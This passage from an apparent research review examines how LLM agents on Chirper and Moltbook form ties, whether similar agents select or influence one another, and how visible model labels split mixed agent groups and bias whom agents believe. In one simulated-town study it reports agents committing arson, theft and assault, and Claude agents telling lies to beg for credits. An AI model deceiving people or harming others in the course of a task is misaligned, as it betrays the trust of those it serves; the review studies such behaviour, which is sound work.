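How quickly an agent forgets may also depend on its setup. Dube and colleagues say the session ends after each visit, but Wilson and colleagues report that OpenClaw kept one session open across their agents' scheduled visits. The two teams used different versions of the software. If many agents keep sessions open, an exchange could influence them for hours or days, which might be long enough for a relationship to form.

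### Predicting an agent's next community

If agents have lasting interests or belong to groups that move together, their past activity should help predict which communities they will join next. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* tested this with nine methods like those websites use to suggest films or products. The methods used nine weeks of Moltbook activity to predict which new communities each agent would join in the tenth.

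The simplest serious method recommended the most popular communities that an agent hadn't yet used. Its top ten suggestions included, on average, 2.32% of the new communities an agent went on to join. Suggesting communities that shared many members with those the agent already used did about as well, at 2.36%. Suggesting communities used by agents with similar histories found only 1.52%, and comparing communities with the content of the agent's own earlier posts found 0.56%.

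These figures are low partly because there are thousands of communities and most agents use very few. One of the better methods did about as well here as in earlier work on a dataset of Amazon books, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that agents differ from people. It is more telling that ranking communities by popularity worked better than the methods that tried to model an agent's individual tastes. This held even for agents with at least 100 posts and comments, so a lack of data isn't the whole explanation.

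Public bios were almost useless for prediction. On their own, they found 0.11% of the new communities, and adding them to other methods did not consistently improve the results. About 37% of the agents had no bio, and the median length of the rest was 33 characters, so this is another test of taglines rather than persona prompts.

Matching agents with similar histories gave poor results, which is evidence against groups of agents moving between communities together. The evidence isn't strong, because most agents had used so few communities that it was hard to tell which agents were similar. A community's popularity may also reflect the site's influence more than the agents' tastes, since the site's instructions and feed direct many agents to the same communities.

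The test also excluded every community an agent had already used. This prevents a method from scoring well just by predicting that agents will return to the same place, but it hides the clearest kind of preference. The test would miss the consistency of an agent that posted in philosophy every day for ten weeks, and it would also miss a faction whose members stayed together in one community.

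## Did similar agents on Chirper find each other or grow alike?

Chirper's operators gave researchers a year of posts and dated follows, so two studies from February 2026 could test whether similar agents had chosen one another (selection) or become alike after connecting (social influence). Chirper is also more promising than Moltbook for studying lasting relationships, since 42.8% of its follow ties were mutual, a share similar to that among people.

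Both studies found signs of selection and of influence. But neither had data on which model wrote each post, and a shared model can produce patterns that look like both.

### How similar were connected agents?

Farnoosh Hashemi and Michael Macy, in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, converted about 7 million posts by 32,000 agents into embeddings and represented each agent by the average of its posts. They used an algorithm to divide the follow network into communities. On average, an agent was 1.22 times as similar to members of its own community as to 100 random agents outside it. The size of this difference is hard to judge from the ratio alone, because cosine similarities of 0.11 and 0.09 give a ratio of 1.22, and so do 0.61 and 0.50.

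Hashemi and Macy tested whether agents were already alike when they connected. For each month, they compared each agent's similarity to the agents it followed with its similarity to those it didn't. The ratio was always above 1 and averaged 1.91. It compares average similarities and doesn't measure the likelihood of following, although Hashemi and Macy describe it as agents being 1.91 times more likely to follow similar agents.

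The ratio may not isolate selection either. Each month's followed group seems to include every agent already followed, not just the newly followed ones, and the formula doesn't limit the similarity to posts written before the follow. If later posts count, influence could also raise the ratio.

Even if two agents were already similar when one followed the other, the follower may not have preferred similar agents. *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) notes that people can end up with contacts like themselves because they had few opportunities to meet anyone else. Chirper's agents could search for posts by keyword. An agent that searched for cats would mostly find agents that posted about cats, so it could follow accounts from the results at random and still end up following similar agents.

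### A sixfold rise among neighbours

Agents' posts somewhat resembled their backstories at first, but the resemblance faded, even though Chirper included the backstory in every prompt. Hashemi and Macy attribute this to interaction with other agents. Posts on Moltbook also drifted away from agents' bios. But on either site, an agent could drift by building on its own earlier posts, without any influence from others.

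The main evidence for influence is that the similarity between neighbours (agents connected by a follow) grew about sixfold over a year of being connected. It grew in the same way among the 4,805 agents without a backstory, so backstories can't have caused it. But these agents had the least in their prompts to steer them away from the model's defaults. Their favourite subjects included AI, cats, food and music. If the model tends to drift towards such subjects, these agents would have become more alike without reading one another's posts.

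Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a sixfold rise must have started at about 0.17 or lower. Jiang and colleagues found similarities of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to unrelated prompts, though with different embedding software. Neighbours may therefore have had little in common when they connected, which suggests that similarity had little influence on whom agents chose.

Part of the rise could come from averaging. Suppose that two agents have written $n$ posts each, that a post by one has an average similarity of $s_b$ to a post by the other, and that two posts by the same agent have an average similarity of $s_w$. The cosine between the agents' averages is then about

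$$\frac{s_b}{s_w+(1-s_w)/n}$$

With one post each, this is $s_b$. As the number of posts grows, it approaches $s_b/s_w$. In their earlier Chirper study, Li and colleagues put $s_w$ at 0.453, which would make the final value 2.2 times the first without any change in what the agents wrote. So if each agent's average covers everything it had written up to that point, accumulation could explain roughly a doubling, but not a sixfold rise.

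It matters more whether agents that never connected also grew alike. Hashemi and Macy don't report how much similarity grew between unconnected agents, and their monthly ratio of neighbours' similarity to that of unconnected agents doesn't settle the matter. If similarity rose from 0.12 to 0.72 between neighbours and from 0.06 to 0.36 between unconnected agents, both would have grown sixfold, and the ratio could stay at 2 all year. The average ratio of 1.91 is also possible if only neighbours grew alike, because each month's figure mixes old ties with new ones.

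Hashemi and Macy also ran 100 random posts from each day through a commercial detector of AI-written text. The posts became easier to detect over the year, a sign that the whole site may have been changing. Hashemi and Macy suggest that agents were reinforcing one another's style, but a change of model could also have had this effect. Any such change would be hard to separate from the effect of being connected, because only connections made in the first weeks could reach a year, and they all did so in the same few weeks of spring 2024.

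Hashemi and Macy also trained a classifier to predict agents' opinions. Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions to the agent's backstory raised accuracy from 83.1% to 85.3% for attitudes to humans, and from 63.1% to 68.0% for political leaning. Each test covered 200 agents, so the gains are roughly five and ten more correct predictions. Neighbours that were similar from the start would help the classifier just as much as neighbours that had influenced the agent.

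### Were there political camps?

Hashemi and Macy identified 1,678 liberal and 310 conservative agents from their posts. They then measured political assortativity, the correlation between the political views of connected agents. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means that agents connect without regard to politics. Political assortativity was 0.13 on Chirper, compared with 0.58 in a human network.

A second measure seems to show the opposite, but most of the apparent polarisation could come from the large share of liberal agents. The measure runs from 0, when the accounts an agent follows are evenly split, to 1, when they are all on one side. Chirper scored 0.78, against 0.33 to 0.42 for people. But 84% of the agents in this analysis were liberal, so an agent that followed others at random would score about $2\times(0.84-0.5)=0.68$.

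Ties between the two sides were also only 0.34 times as common as expected, but this may be because conservative agents had few ties of any kind, rather than because they kept to themselves. If the expected number was based on how many agents each side had, this figure is consistent with an assortativity of 0.13 only if conservatives made up 16% of the agents but about 5% of the ends of ties.

### Gendered language and the choice of whom to follow

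Fadaei, Moran and Yasseri, in *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents*, separated selection from influence more formally. They studied 20,080 English-language agents with at least 100 posts each. GPT-4o mini scored each agent's combined posts for each week from 0 (masculine language) to 100 (feminine language). The scores reflect stereotypes; a week of posts about extreme sports and business meetings, for example, scored 20. As a check, the researchers had the model score 1,000 human Twitter users, and its scores matched the users' recorded gender 84% of the time.

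Individual agents' scores moved up and down a lot, but in every week, agents that followed one another had more similar scores than agents in randomised networks. To find out whether similarity affected new follows, Fadaei and colleagues looked at pairs in which agent $i$ did not yet follow agent $j$. Their model estimates the probability $p_{ij}$ that $i$ follows $j$ by the next week:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\phi_{\text{edges}}+\phi_{\text{mutual}}\,m_{ji}+\phi_{\text{abs}}\,|X_i-X_j|$$

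The first term sets the general rate of new follows. The second accounts for following back, with $m_{ji}$ equal to 1 if $j$ already follows $i$ and 0 otherwise. The third measures the difference between the two agents' scores in standard deviations. If $\phi_{\text{abs}}$ is negative, a larger difference makes a follow less likely.

In weeks 1 to 8, the odds of a new follow fell by 17.5% for each standard deviation of difference between two agents' scores. The odds were therefore 32% lower for agents two standard deviations apart than for agents with the same score. In weeks 9 to 16, the estimate was not clearly different from no effect, and in weeks 17 to 32, agents slightly favoured others with different scores. A preference for similar agents returned towards the end of the year.

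The first eight weeks are the most useful part of either study for judging the role of a shared model. They ran from May to late June 2023, when Chirper's agents ran on ChatGPT, according to Li and colleagues. Agents connected according to how they wrote even though they used the same kind of model, so differences between model families can't explain the pattern. Personas are a likely reason, since owners could specify an agent's gender. Shared interests are another, because agents that post about extreme sports may find one another through the subject and also score as masculine.

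This preference is still modest, and it may be weaker than it looks. The equation has no term for agents' tendency to follow accounts already followed by those they follow. In a network where neighbours are already similar, that tendency alone would produce more ties between similar agents.

### Did agents move towards those they followed?

To measure influence, Fadaei and colleagues modelled how much each agent's score changed from one week to the next:

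$$\Delta X_{it}=\varphi X_{i,t-1}+\gamma_{\text{inf}}\,\bar X_{N(i),t-1}+\alpha_i+\tau_t+\varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\Delta X_{it}$ is the change in agent $i$'s score in week $t$, and $X_{i,t-1}$ is its score the week before. A negative $\varphi$ means an agent with an unusually high score tends to fall back towards its normal level. The term $\bar X_{N(i),t-1}$ is the previous week's average score among the agents that $i$ follows. A positive $\gamma_{\text{inf}}$ means agents move towards that average, which indicates influence.

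Of the remaining terms, $\alpha_i$ covers whatever stays constant about an agent, such as a fixed persona, and $\tau_t$ covers anything that affects all agents equally in a given week. $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder.

An agent and its followees can influence each other at the same time, which would distort a simple regression. Fadaei and colleagues therefore also ran an instrumental-variable regression, which predicts the followees' average score from the scores of the agents they follow and uses only the predicted part. This works if those agents two steps away can affect the original agent only through its direct followees. The table shows both estimates of $\gamma_{\text{inf}}$, in standard deviations.

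| Weeks | Simple regression | Instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 0.03 | −0.07 (not significant) |
| 9–16 | −0.02 | −0.79 (not significant) |
| 17–24 | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |
| 25–32 | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.03 (not significant) |
| 33–40 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 41–48 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 49–52 | 0.01 | 0.44 (not significant) |

Peer influence shows up in both methods only in weeks 33 to 48. Even then, an agent's own habits mattered more than its peers did. In weeks 41 to 48, the coefficient on an agent's own previous score was −0.82 in the simple regression, about 16 times the size of the peer effect. In the instrumental-variable version, it was more than three times the size of the peer effect.

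Fadaei and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sequence familiar from human networks, in which people first choose similar friends and later become more like them. The change of models could also explain it. Chirper moved from OpenAI's models to open-source ones around July 2023, which falls in weeks 9 to 14, when the early preference for similar agents disappeared. The network was also becoming denser, so the timing doesn't show which change was responsible.

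It is unclear which models the platform used next. The study's appendix describes a large pool of variants but says that the platform mainly used Claude 3.7 during the study period. Anthropic did not release that model until February 2025, ten months after the study's data ends.

### How an unrecorded model can imitate both

In a hypothetical group of 100 agents, half run on model A and half on model B. Agents on A always score 60 on some measure of style and agents on B always score 40, regardless of their personas or what they read. If 80% of follow ties connect agents on the same model, that pattern could arise even if no agent prefers others with a similar style. Fadaei and colleagues report that Chirper showed agents a small set of candidate actions, usually drawn from recent activity. If the site introduced B later and mostly showed new agents other new agents, agents would mainly follow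 others on the same model.

To calculate the assortativity, replace the scores with +1 for A and −1 for B, which doesn't affect the correlation. If the ties between models run equally in both directions, the average at each end is 0 and the variance is 1. The correlation is then the average product of the two ends, which is +1 for a tie within a model and −1 for a tie between models:

$$r=0.8\times(+1)+0.2\times(-1)=0.6$$

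This assortativity of 0.6 is slightly higher than the political assortativity of 0.58 in the human network, even though no agent has responded to a persona or to another agent. Real agents on the same model would vary in their scores. If the model accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores and the rest is unrelated to who follows whom, the assortativity falls to a quarter of 0.6, or 0.15.

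If each agent's model were recorded, a researcher could subtract the model's average score from each of its agents' scores and recalculate the assortativity. In the example, the assortativity would disappear, because all the similarity came from the model. If agents had connected because of their personas or influenced one another, agents on the same model would still resemble their neighbours more than they resembled other agents on that model.

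A model update can also look like influence between agents. Suppose the developer of model A updates it, and its agents now score about 70 instead of 60, with some random variation from week to week. The average score of an A agent's followees rises from 56 to 64, because 80% of them also run on A. For a B agent, it rises only from 44 to 46.

The week term $\tau_t$ removes the site-wide average rise of 5 points, but this leaves A's agents 5 points above the adjustment and B's agents 5 points below it. The agent term $\alpha_i$ doesn't remove this difference, because A's agents have changed. An agent's own last score is a noisy measure of its new level, while the average of its many followees is more reliable. The regression would therefore give a positive $\gamma_{\text{inf}}$, even though every A agent changed because of the update and would have changed just as much alone.

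The instrumental variable wouldn't solve this, because the method assumes that agents two steps away are connected to an agent's behaviour only through its followees. About 68% of the agents two steps from an A agent would also run on A ($0.8^2+0.2^2$), so the update would directly change their scores as well as its own.

Week terms remove the effect of an update that affects all agents equally. Hashemi and Macy did not make this adjustment when they measured neighbours' growing similarity, so their result could partly reflect updates, whether or not those affected all agents equally.

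This evidence does not show that the model caused the patterns on Chirper, and the early preference for similar agents shows that something else also contributed. But models do affect the measures these studies use. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites earlier work in which classifiers built on text embeddings identified which of five chat systems had written a text 97.1% of the time. Agents on the same model would therefore tend to have more similar embeddings, even with different personas.

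### The same gap on Moltbook

In *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) followed 42 Moltbook communities from late January to early May 2026 to try to separate selection from influence. On average, a newcomer's first post had a similarity of 0.47 to the community it joined and 0.34 to another community chosen at random. Agents active for at least 10 of the 18 weeks generally did not grow more alike. Li, Han and colleagues conclude that communities develop their own style by attracting and keeping agents that already fit, not by changing them.

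Subject matter could explain much of the gap, since a first post in a cybersecurity community will usually be about cybersecurity. The finding about long-term members is more informative and agrees with Li, Li and Zhou's evidence that individual agents change little. But it differs from the late influence on Chirper, perhaps because Chirper gave agents summaries of their past encounters with one another.

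To account for model updates, Li, Han and colleagues subtracted the site's average embedding for each week. Similarity still trended upward in 32 of the 42 communities, significantly so in 21. The subtraction removes changes that affect the whole site, but not the effect of updating one model whose agents are concentrated in a few communities, and the dataset doesn't record models or persona prompts.

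Public profiles can't show which model most agents run. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that only 1.5% of Moltbook's agents name a model in their bio, and 89% of those name Claude. Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, searched the introductory posts of 10,465 agents for model names. They labelled 3,673 agents, but 2,359 of those labels were "OpenClaw", which is the software and not the model. Claude accounted for 1,014 of the remaining 1,314. A keyword search can also mislabel an agent that merely mentions Claude. Lin and colleagues consider it infeasible to control fully for the mix of models.

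Researchers could instead try to infer the model from an agent's writing. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, identified the base model with 98% accuracy from a few turns of conversation. Whole conversations also contain phrasing and formatting, so identification was much easier than the one-word answers in Parikh's census had suggested. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) finds that identification gets harder when the candidate models are similar or another model has paraphrased the text.

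Inferred labels also risk circular reasoning. If a classifier assigns agents to the same model because they write alike, their similar writing can't then be used as evidence that sharing a model makes agents alike. The classifier would need to be trained on agents whose models are known and whose personas vary widely, so that it doesn't sort agents by persona instead of model. For Chirper, researchers would need samples from models in use in 2023, some of which may no longer be available.

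### Data for a proper test

Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas proved that selection and influence are generally impossible to separate in observational data when an unrecorded trait affects both whom people connect with and what they later do. Such traits can be hard even to define in humans, but an agent's model and most of the other inputs that matter are easy to record.

| Record | What it would help establish |
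|---|---|
| Model and exact version for each post | Whether neighbours are still alike when they run on the same model |
| Date of every model change | Whether agents changed together because of an update |
| Persona, platform instructions and memory in each prompt | Which similarities came from the text the agents were given |
| Posts and accounts shown to each agent | Whether agents preferred similar accounts or rarely saw others |
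| Dates of follows and unfollows | Whether similarity came before or after the connection |
| Owner of each agent | Whether one person created the whole group |

The version matters because providers sometimes change the model behind a service without telling its users, as White and colleagues note. An agent's writing could therefore change while its owner's settings stay the same. Researchers would also need to follow pairs of unconnected agents with the same models and similar personas over the same weeks as the connected pairs.

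A further test would run copies of the Chirper agents with the same models and backstories but no access to one another's posts. If the isolated copies grew alike at the same rate as the agents on the site, the site agents' growing similarity wouldn't be evidence that they influenced one another. *Physics of Agents* (2026) uses a similar baseline, which predicts an agent's next opinion only from its persona and the question, ignoring communication.

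Chirper's operators are well placed to provide these records because they ran the models, stored the backstories and chose what to show each agent. On Moltbook, researchers would need records from both the site and the owners. Owners also choose the model, perhaps to suit the persona, so even complete records might not fully separate the model's effect from the persona's. Randomly assigning models to new agents, which researchers can do in laboratory experiments, would separate them.

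Chirper's switch of models in July 2023 could still serve as a natural experiment if the company moved some agents before others and kept logs. Researchers could look at agents still on the old model whose neighbours had already switched. If agents influenced each other, these agents should have begun to write more like their neighbours, but if the model alone caused the similarity, their writing should have stayed the same until their own switch.

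## Do mixed groups of agents divide by model, by label or by persona?

Unlike those studying Chirper or Moltbook, researchers who run their own agents can choose each one's model, persona and visible label, then see which of these a group divides along. The simplest experiments vary only the model.

### One town, five populations

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built a simulated town with more than 40 locations and put ten agents in it for 15 days. Each agent had a role, such as explorer or conflict mediator, and died if its energy ran out. Agents could pass laws with 70% of the vote. They could also punch one another, steal and burn down buildings, though their instructions described these as crimes. Four copies of the town each ran on a single model. A fifth mixed three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT agents.

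| Underlying model | Alive after 15 days in its own town | Share of actions that broke the rules, own town | Share of actions that broke the rules, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The Grok agents died out within four days, amid violence and arson. The GPT-5-mini agents broke few rules, but they never voted on anything and also died out. The Claude agents passed laws constantly, and 98% of their 332 votes were in favour. They committed no crimes, but they told more verified lies than any other population, usually by begging for credits while they still had some. In the mixed town, three of the ten agents survived.

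Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and say that the overall outcome was consistent. They don't say how many runs they did, and every figure comes from a single run of each town. The differences between the single-model towns are probably too large to be due to chance, but the comparisons with the mixed town are less reliable.

They base their claim that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours on one of those comparisons. Grok agents broke the rules about a tenth as often in the mixed town as in the Grok town, and they attribute this to a law-abiding majority. Yet they also describe the Claude agents in the mixed town as surrounded by a rule-breaking majority. A simpler explanation is that a fight needs someone to hit back, as the victim of the first punch in the Grok town did at once, and a town with only three Grok agents has fewer residents likely to do so.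 The mixed town's Grok figure also covers only three of the ten roles included in the Grok town's figure.

Factors other than the model also mattered. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 offences in the mixed town, while the third committed three. A Claude agent called Kade also committed three, all against one of those two Gemini agents, which had burned down Kade's home twice. Kade's offences look more like a personal grudge than a conflict between model families.

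It is unclear whether the mixed town split into camps. Only a little over half of its votes favoured proposals, which could result from two opposed blocs or from ten agents with different priorities. Akkil and colleagues don't break down votes or friendships by model. The nearest thing to an alliance is what they call a research programme between the two Claude agents. Their main evidence for it is a blog post by one of the agents that cites four earlier papers, including one by the other agent. They have released the voting records, so others could check for blocs.

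The agents in this town also had little information to help them side with others that ran on the same model. Each agent's prompt named its own model, but the list of residents showed only names, wealth and locations.

### Different roles in a group chat

*Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) compared mixed and single-model groups over many more runs, 208 in all, across 12 versions of a group chat. In the main version, seven models planned a food delivery app together. An eighth posted only error messages because its host had withdrawn it. The prompt gave each agent a neutral name, such as Agent-A, and the names of the others. Two language models then checked each message for behaviors such as making small talk, taking the lead, agreeing with somebody or giving technical detail.

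An agent's profile is the set of rates at which it did five of these things in its messages. The cosine between two profiles measures how similarly the two agents behaved.

| Version of the chat | Average similarity between agents' profiles |
|---|---|
| Different models, neutral names | 0.56 |
| Different models, no list of the other agents | 0.56 |
| Different models, no name for the agent itself | 0.68 |
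| Different models, real model names | 0.77 |
| Eight copies of one model | 0.85 |
| Different models, empty prompt | 0.89 |

The gap between 0.56 and 0.85 is large and statistically reliable, so agents on different models behaved less alike than copies of one model. But all the copies ran on LLaMA 3.3 70B, and copies of another model might behave more alike or less alike.

With an empty prompt, the seven models behaved as similarly to one another as the copies did. The differences between models therefore seem to depend on the agents knowing something about their situation. Which information matters is unclear, because leaving out only the agent's name or only the list of others had no significant effect.

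El Kandoussi also ran each agent alone and found that 4.2% of messages showed any of the five behaviours, compared with 64.3% in the group, and concluded that the profiles emerge from interaction. However, an agent working alone has nobody to agree with or lead, so most of the behaviours could hardly have appeared.

Real model names made the agents more alike. All of them gave more technical detail and spent less effort leading and agreeing. This doesn't show that labels work against factions, because a profile records how often an agent agrees but not with whom. For example, two agents that spend half their messages supporting opposite sides would have identical profiles.

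### Two games with nothing to win for one's own side

Del Giudice and colleagues recorded who agreed with whom in groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents, drawn from three, four and five families of open-weight models respectively. The families were Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron and Qwen, with GLM added in the largest groups. In half of the settings every family had the same number of agents, and in the other half one family had more than the rest.

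The groups played two games. In Leader Election, every agent votes in each round, and the group succeeds when one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes. In Exclusion, the agents vote to remove one another. An agent leaves when about two thirds of those remaining vote against it, and the group succeeds once it has shrunk to the starting size of its smallest family or below. In both games, each agent sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. Groups had 20 rounds, or 30 in the largest Exclusion games. No agent gained anything by helping its own family.

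The settings differed in how the agents were labelled. In the setting without labels, the researchers referred to each agent in its prompt only as "an agent" and listed the others by number. In the settings with labels, they used a description such as "a Qwen agent" and put a family name beside every number. These names were either true or shuffled so that every agent had a false one. In other games, the researchers replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral. They ran 50 games in each setting.

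### How to measure a split

The researchers measure homophily with the edge density ratio, which compares how often votes match after messages between same-label agents and between different-label agents:

$$\text{EDR}=\frac{\sum_{\text{same}}w\,/\,N_{\text{same}}}{\sum_{\text{different}}w\,/\,N_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $w$ is the rate of matching votes for one pair, and $N$ is the number of possible pairs, counting each direction separately. Pairs that never exchanged a message add zero to the sum.

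Suppose that three teal and three coral agents play. Each has two peers of its own colour and three of the other, which makes 12 same-colour pairs and 18 mixed ones. Agents send messages along 8 of the 12 same-colour pairs, and the recipient's next vote matches 60% of the time. They also send messages along 9 of the 18 mixed pairs, with a match 40% of the time. The ratio is then

$$\frac{8\times0.6\,/\,12}{9\times0.4\,/\,18}=\frac{0.4}{0.2}=2$$

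Among pairs that were in contact, agents were 1.5 times as likely to match their own colour as the other (60% to 40%). The rest of the twofold difference comes from agents writing to their own colour more often. A match doesn't prove persuasion, since two teal agents that both wanted a teal leader from the start will match without either influencing the other.

The other half of their test for factionalism uses adjusted mutual information, which measures how much better an agent's community predicts its label than random groups of the same sizes would.

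In the six-agent example, one all-teal community and one all-coral community would score 1. If each community had two agents of one colour and one of the other, the score would be −0.11, which is below zero because this is the worst match possible with communities of this size. A random split into two communities of three would match the colours perfectly one time in ten, so a single game is weak evidence. The researchers therefore require significant results on both measures across all 50 games.

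### Groups followed the label, even when it was false

All 24 settings in which agents had family names, whether true or false, met the definition of factionalism, while none of the 12 settings without labels did. The table gives the range of adjusted mutual information across group sizes.

| Labels the agents saw | Grouping tested | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
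| True family names | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| False family names | Visible labels | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| False family names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |

When agents had false names, the groups matched the true families closely enough to meet the definition in only two settings. Both had nine agents in families of four, three and two. With those family sizes, giving every agent a false name always puts all the members of at least one family under the same name, so some overlap between names and families was inevitable.

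Every group also divided by colour. In Exclusion games with three agents of each colour, the score was 0.82 when colours matched families and 0.95 when they cut across them. Agents on the same model often ended up on opposite sides because their prompts gave them different colours, at least in groups that also contained other models. The groups split by label rather than by model, as the visible-label explanation predicts.

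Without labels, agents don't divide by model, perhaps partly because they usually can't identify their own model. When asked for their family under the game's prompt with no label, models answered correctly 35% of the time. With a false label in the prompt, they repeated the label 78% of the time and named their true family 11% of the time. No message in the 12-agent games mentioned a model family when agents had no labels, but about 60% of the Leader Election messages did when agents had true labels.

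Agents might still recognise peers by their style, so Del Giudice and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to its peers' messages and votes. Messages from the same model scored slightly higher whatever the labels were. Votes from the same family also scored only slightly higher without labels, but the gap grew when labels were shown, and it followed the visible name. The similarity in style hardly affected whose vote an agent adopted.

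The underlying model still mattered somewhat. In Leader Election, groups split more sharply with true family names than with false ones in all six comparisons. Models noticing the false names can't fully explain this, since colours had a similar effect. In balanced groups of nine, the score was 0.43 when colours matched families and 0.28 when they didn't. Agents on the same model may vote somewhat alike regardless of labels, which would strengthen a split along a label they share.

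Agents also showed a slight preference for their own model family in some unlabelled games. In balanced groups of 12 playing Leader Election, the edge density ratio was 1.16, but it fell to 0.99 when the researchers gave every model the same temperature and other sampling settings. An apparent preference for the same family can therefore come from differences in sampling settings. The effect of labels persisted under the matched settings, and also when the researchers repeated the games without Gemma.

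### Was there really nothing at stake?

The labels could be useful to the agents even though Del Giudice and colleagues describe their games as having no stakes. A group that has to agree on a leader needs some reason to pick one, even when any leader will do. The label was the only visible difference between candidates apart from a number and whatever they wrote. The agents also had a reason to care who won, because according to the prompt only the leader would speak to humans for the group.

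Exclusion may encourage camps even more than Leader Election does, which could explain why Exclusion groups split more sharply. In a balanced group of nine, the game ends when three agents remain, which is the size of one family. Once the families are visible, an obvious plan is for one family to remove everyone else. A model may also try to avoid being removed itself.

The agents' messages resemble party politics. In one Leader Election game, an agent that was actually running on Qwen announced that it was switching its vote because support for a Qwen candidate "weakens our collective influence" as GPT agents.

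These features may have made the splits larger, but they don't undermine the comparison between conditions, because the rules were the same with and without labels. The researchers also tried a version in which groups elected a leader whose answer to a difficult science question would count for everyone, so agents had a good reason to back whoever was right. They still divided by label, with scores of 0.28 to 0.40 when the labels were true family names and at most 0.05 without labels.

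### The cost of showing labels

Groups that could see family names took longer to decide and failed more often.

| Game | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels | Change in tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | +76% |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | +82% |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | +86% |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | +37% |
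| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | +35% |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | +14% |
| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% | +10% |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% | +9% |

Del Giudice and colleagues summarise this as a fall in average success across the two games from 96% to 81%, with 30% more rounds and 55% more tokens. The averages for success and rounds leave out the 25-agent Exclusion games, which almost always failed in every condition.

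It is less certain that the division itself caused the failures. The labels produced both, and they could have slowed the groups in other ways, such as by giving agents more to discuss. The results with false labels offer some support for division as a cause. In 12-agent Leader Election, false labels divided the groups less sharply than true labels did, and success fell only to 96%, compared with 86% under true labels.

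### Believing one's own side

Backing a leader from one's own group does limited harm if agents still judge facts for themselves. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) tested whether they do, using a method based on Solomon Asch's experiments from the 1950s, in which people often went along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line.

The study tested 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on nine sets of multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered each question alone. If it was right, it saw the question again with answers from seven other participants, who all chose the same wrong option. The researchers made up these participants and wrote their answers in advance. The table shows how often the model switched to the wrong answer.

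| Who gave the wrong answer | Model answers at once | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without labels | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Participants from its own family | 16.4% (not significant) | 8.1% (not significant) |
| Participants from another family | 6.9% | 4.7% (not significant) |
| Participants with its own colour | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| Participants with another colour | 4.2% | 4.8% |

Compared with participants without labels, the rise for a model's own family narrowly missed significance (p = 0.086), although 10 of the 12 models moved in that direction. Soffer and colleagues attribute this to Llama-3.2-3B, which switched 40.8% of the time without labels and less often with any label. The rise is significant without this model, but they identified it after seeing the results, so another experiment would have to confirm the effect.

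The fall for another family is significant, but that family was always called GPT, so models might be discounting answers from GPT in particular. No experiment swapped the names to check, but reversing the two colours gave almost the same results, which makes a general bias against outsiders more plausible.

The most relevant comparison for factions is between a model's own family and another family. That gap was 9.5 percentage points when models answered immediately and 3.4 points when they reasoned first. Agents that listen slightly more to their own side and much less to outsiders could end up with different beliefs.

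A lone dissenter made the model more likely to adopt a wrong answer in some cases. When six participants from the model's own family were wrong and one labelled GPT was right, the model switched to the wrong answer 21.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% when all seven were wrong. Perhaps the contrast made the group boundary more noticeable. A correction from an outsider could therefore strengthen a mistake in a mixed group.

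Step-by-step reasoning weakened these effects, but it didn't prevent the splits in Del Giudice and colleagues' games, where agents often reasoned at great length. Reasoning may help agents more with checking facts than with choosing whom to support. In one of the science games, a Qwen agent worked out the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent with a wrong one, on the grounds that Qwen models were usually reliable. A round later, after hearing from two Qwen agents, it adopted the wrong answer too. The group elected its candidate and failed.

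### Similar personas

A persona gives agents more to identify with than a colour does. In *Truth or Tribe*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a persona and showed it two peers, one with a similar persona and the other with a dissimilar one. They took the agent's persona from a large public collection and had a language model write variants that ranged from almost identical to unrelated. The agents ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3-8B.

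In the basic test, the agent had already answered a question correctly, and two peers then each argued for a different wrong answer. The agent more often adopted the answer from the peer whose persona was more like its own, and this preference grew as the difference between the two peers' personas widened. It also accepted the same wrong answer more readily from a similar peer than from a dissimilar one, so the quality of the argument can't explain the result.

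The preference nearly vanished when Lei and colleagues hid the peers' personas. The personas worked as labels, which the agent had to see for favouritism to arise. A hidden persona can still affect whom an agent meets by shaping what the agent writes about, as may have happened on Chirper.

Further tests used GPT-4o alone. Similar peers who were wrong had more influence than dissimilar ones, even when outnumbered three to one. Favouritism was stronger on subjects where the model was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and bias across 57 subjects. Telling the model to ignore identity and judge only the logic reduced the bias more than either of two more elaborate remedies.

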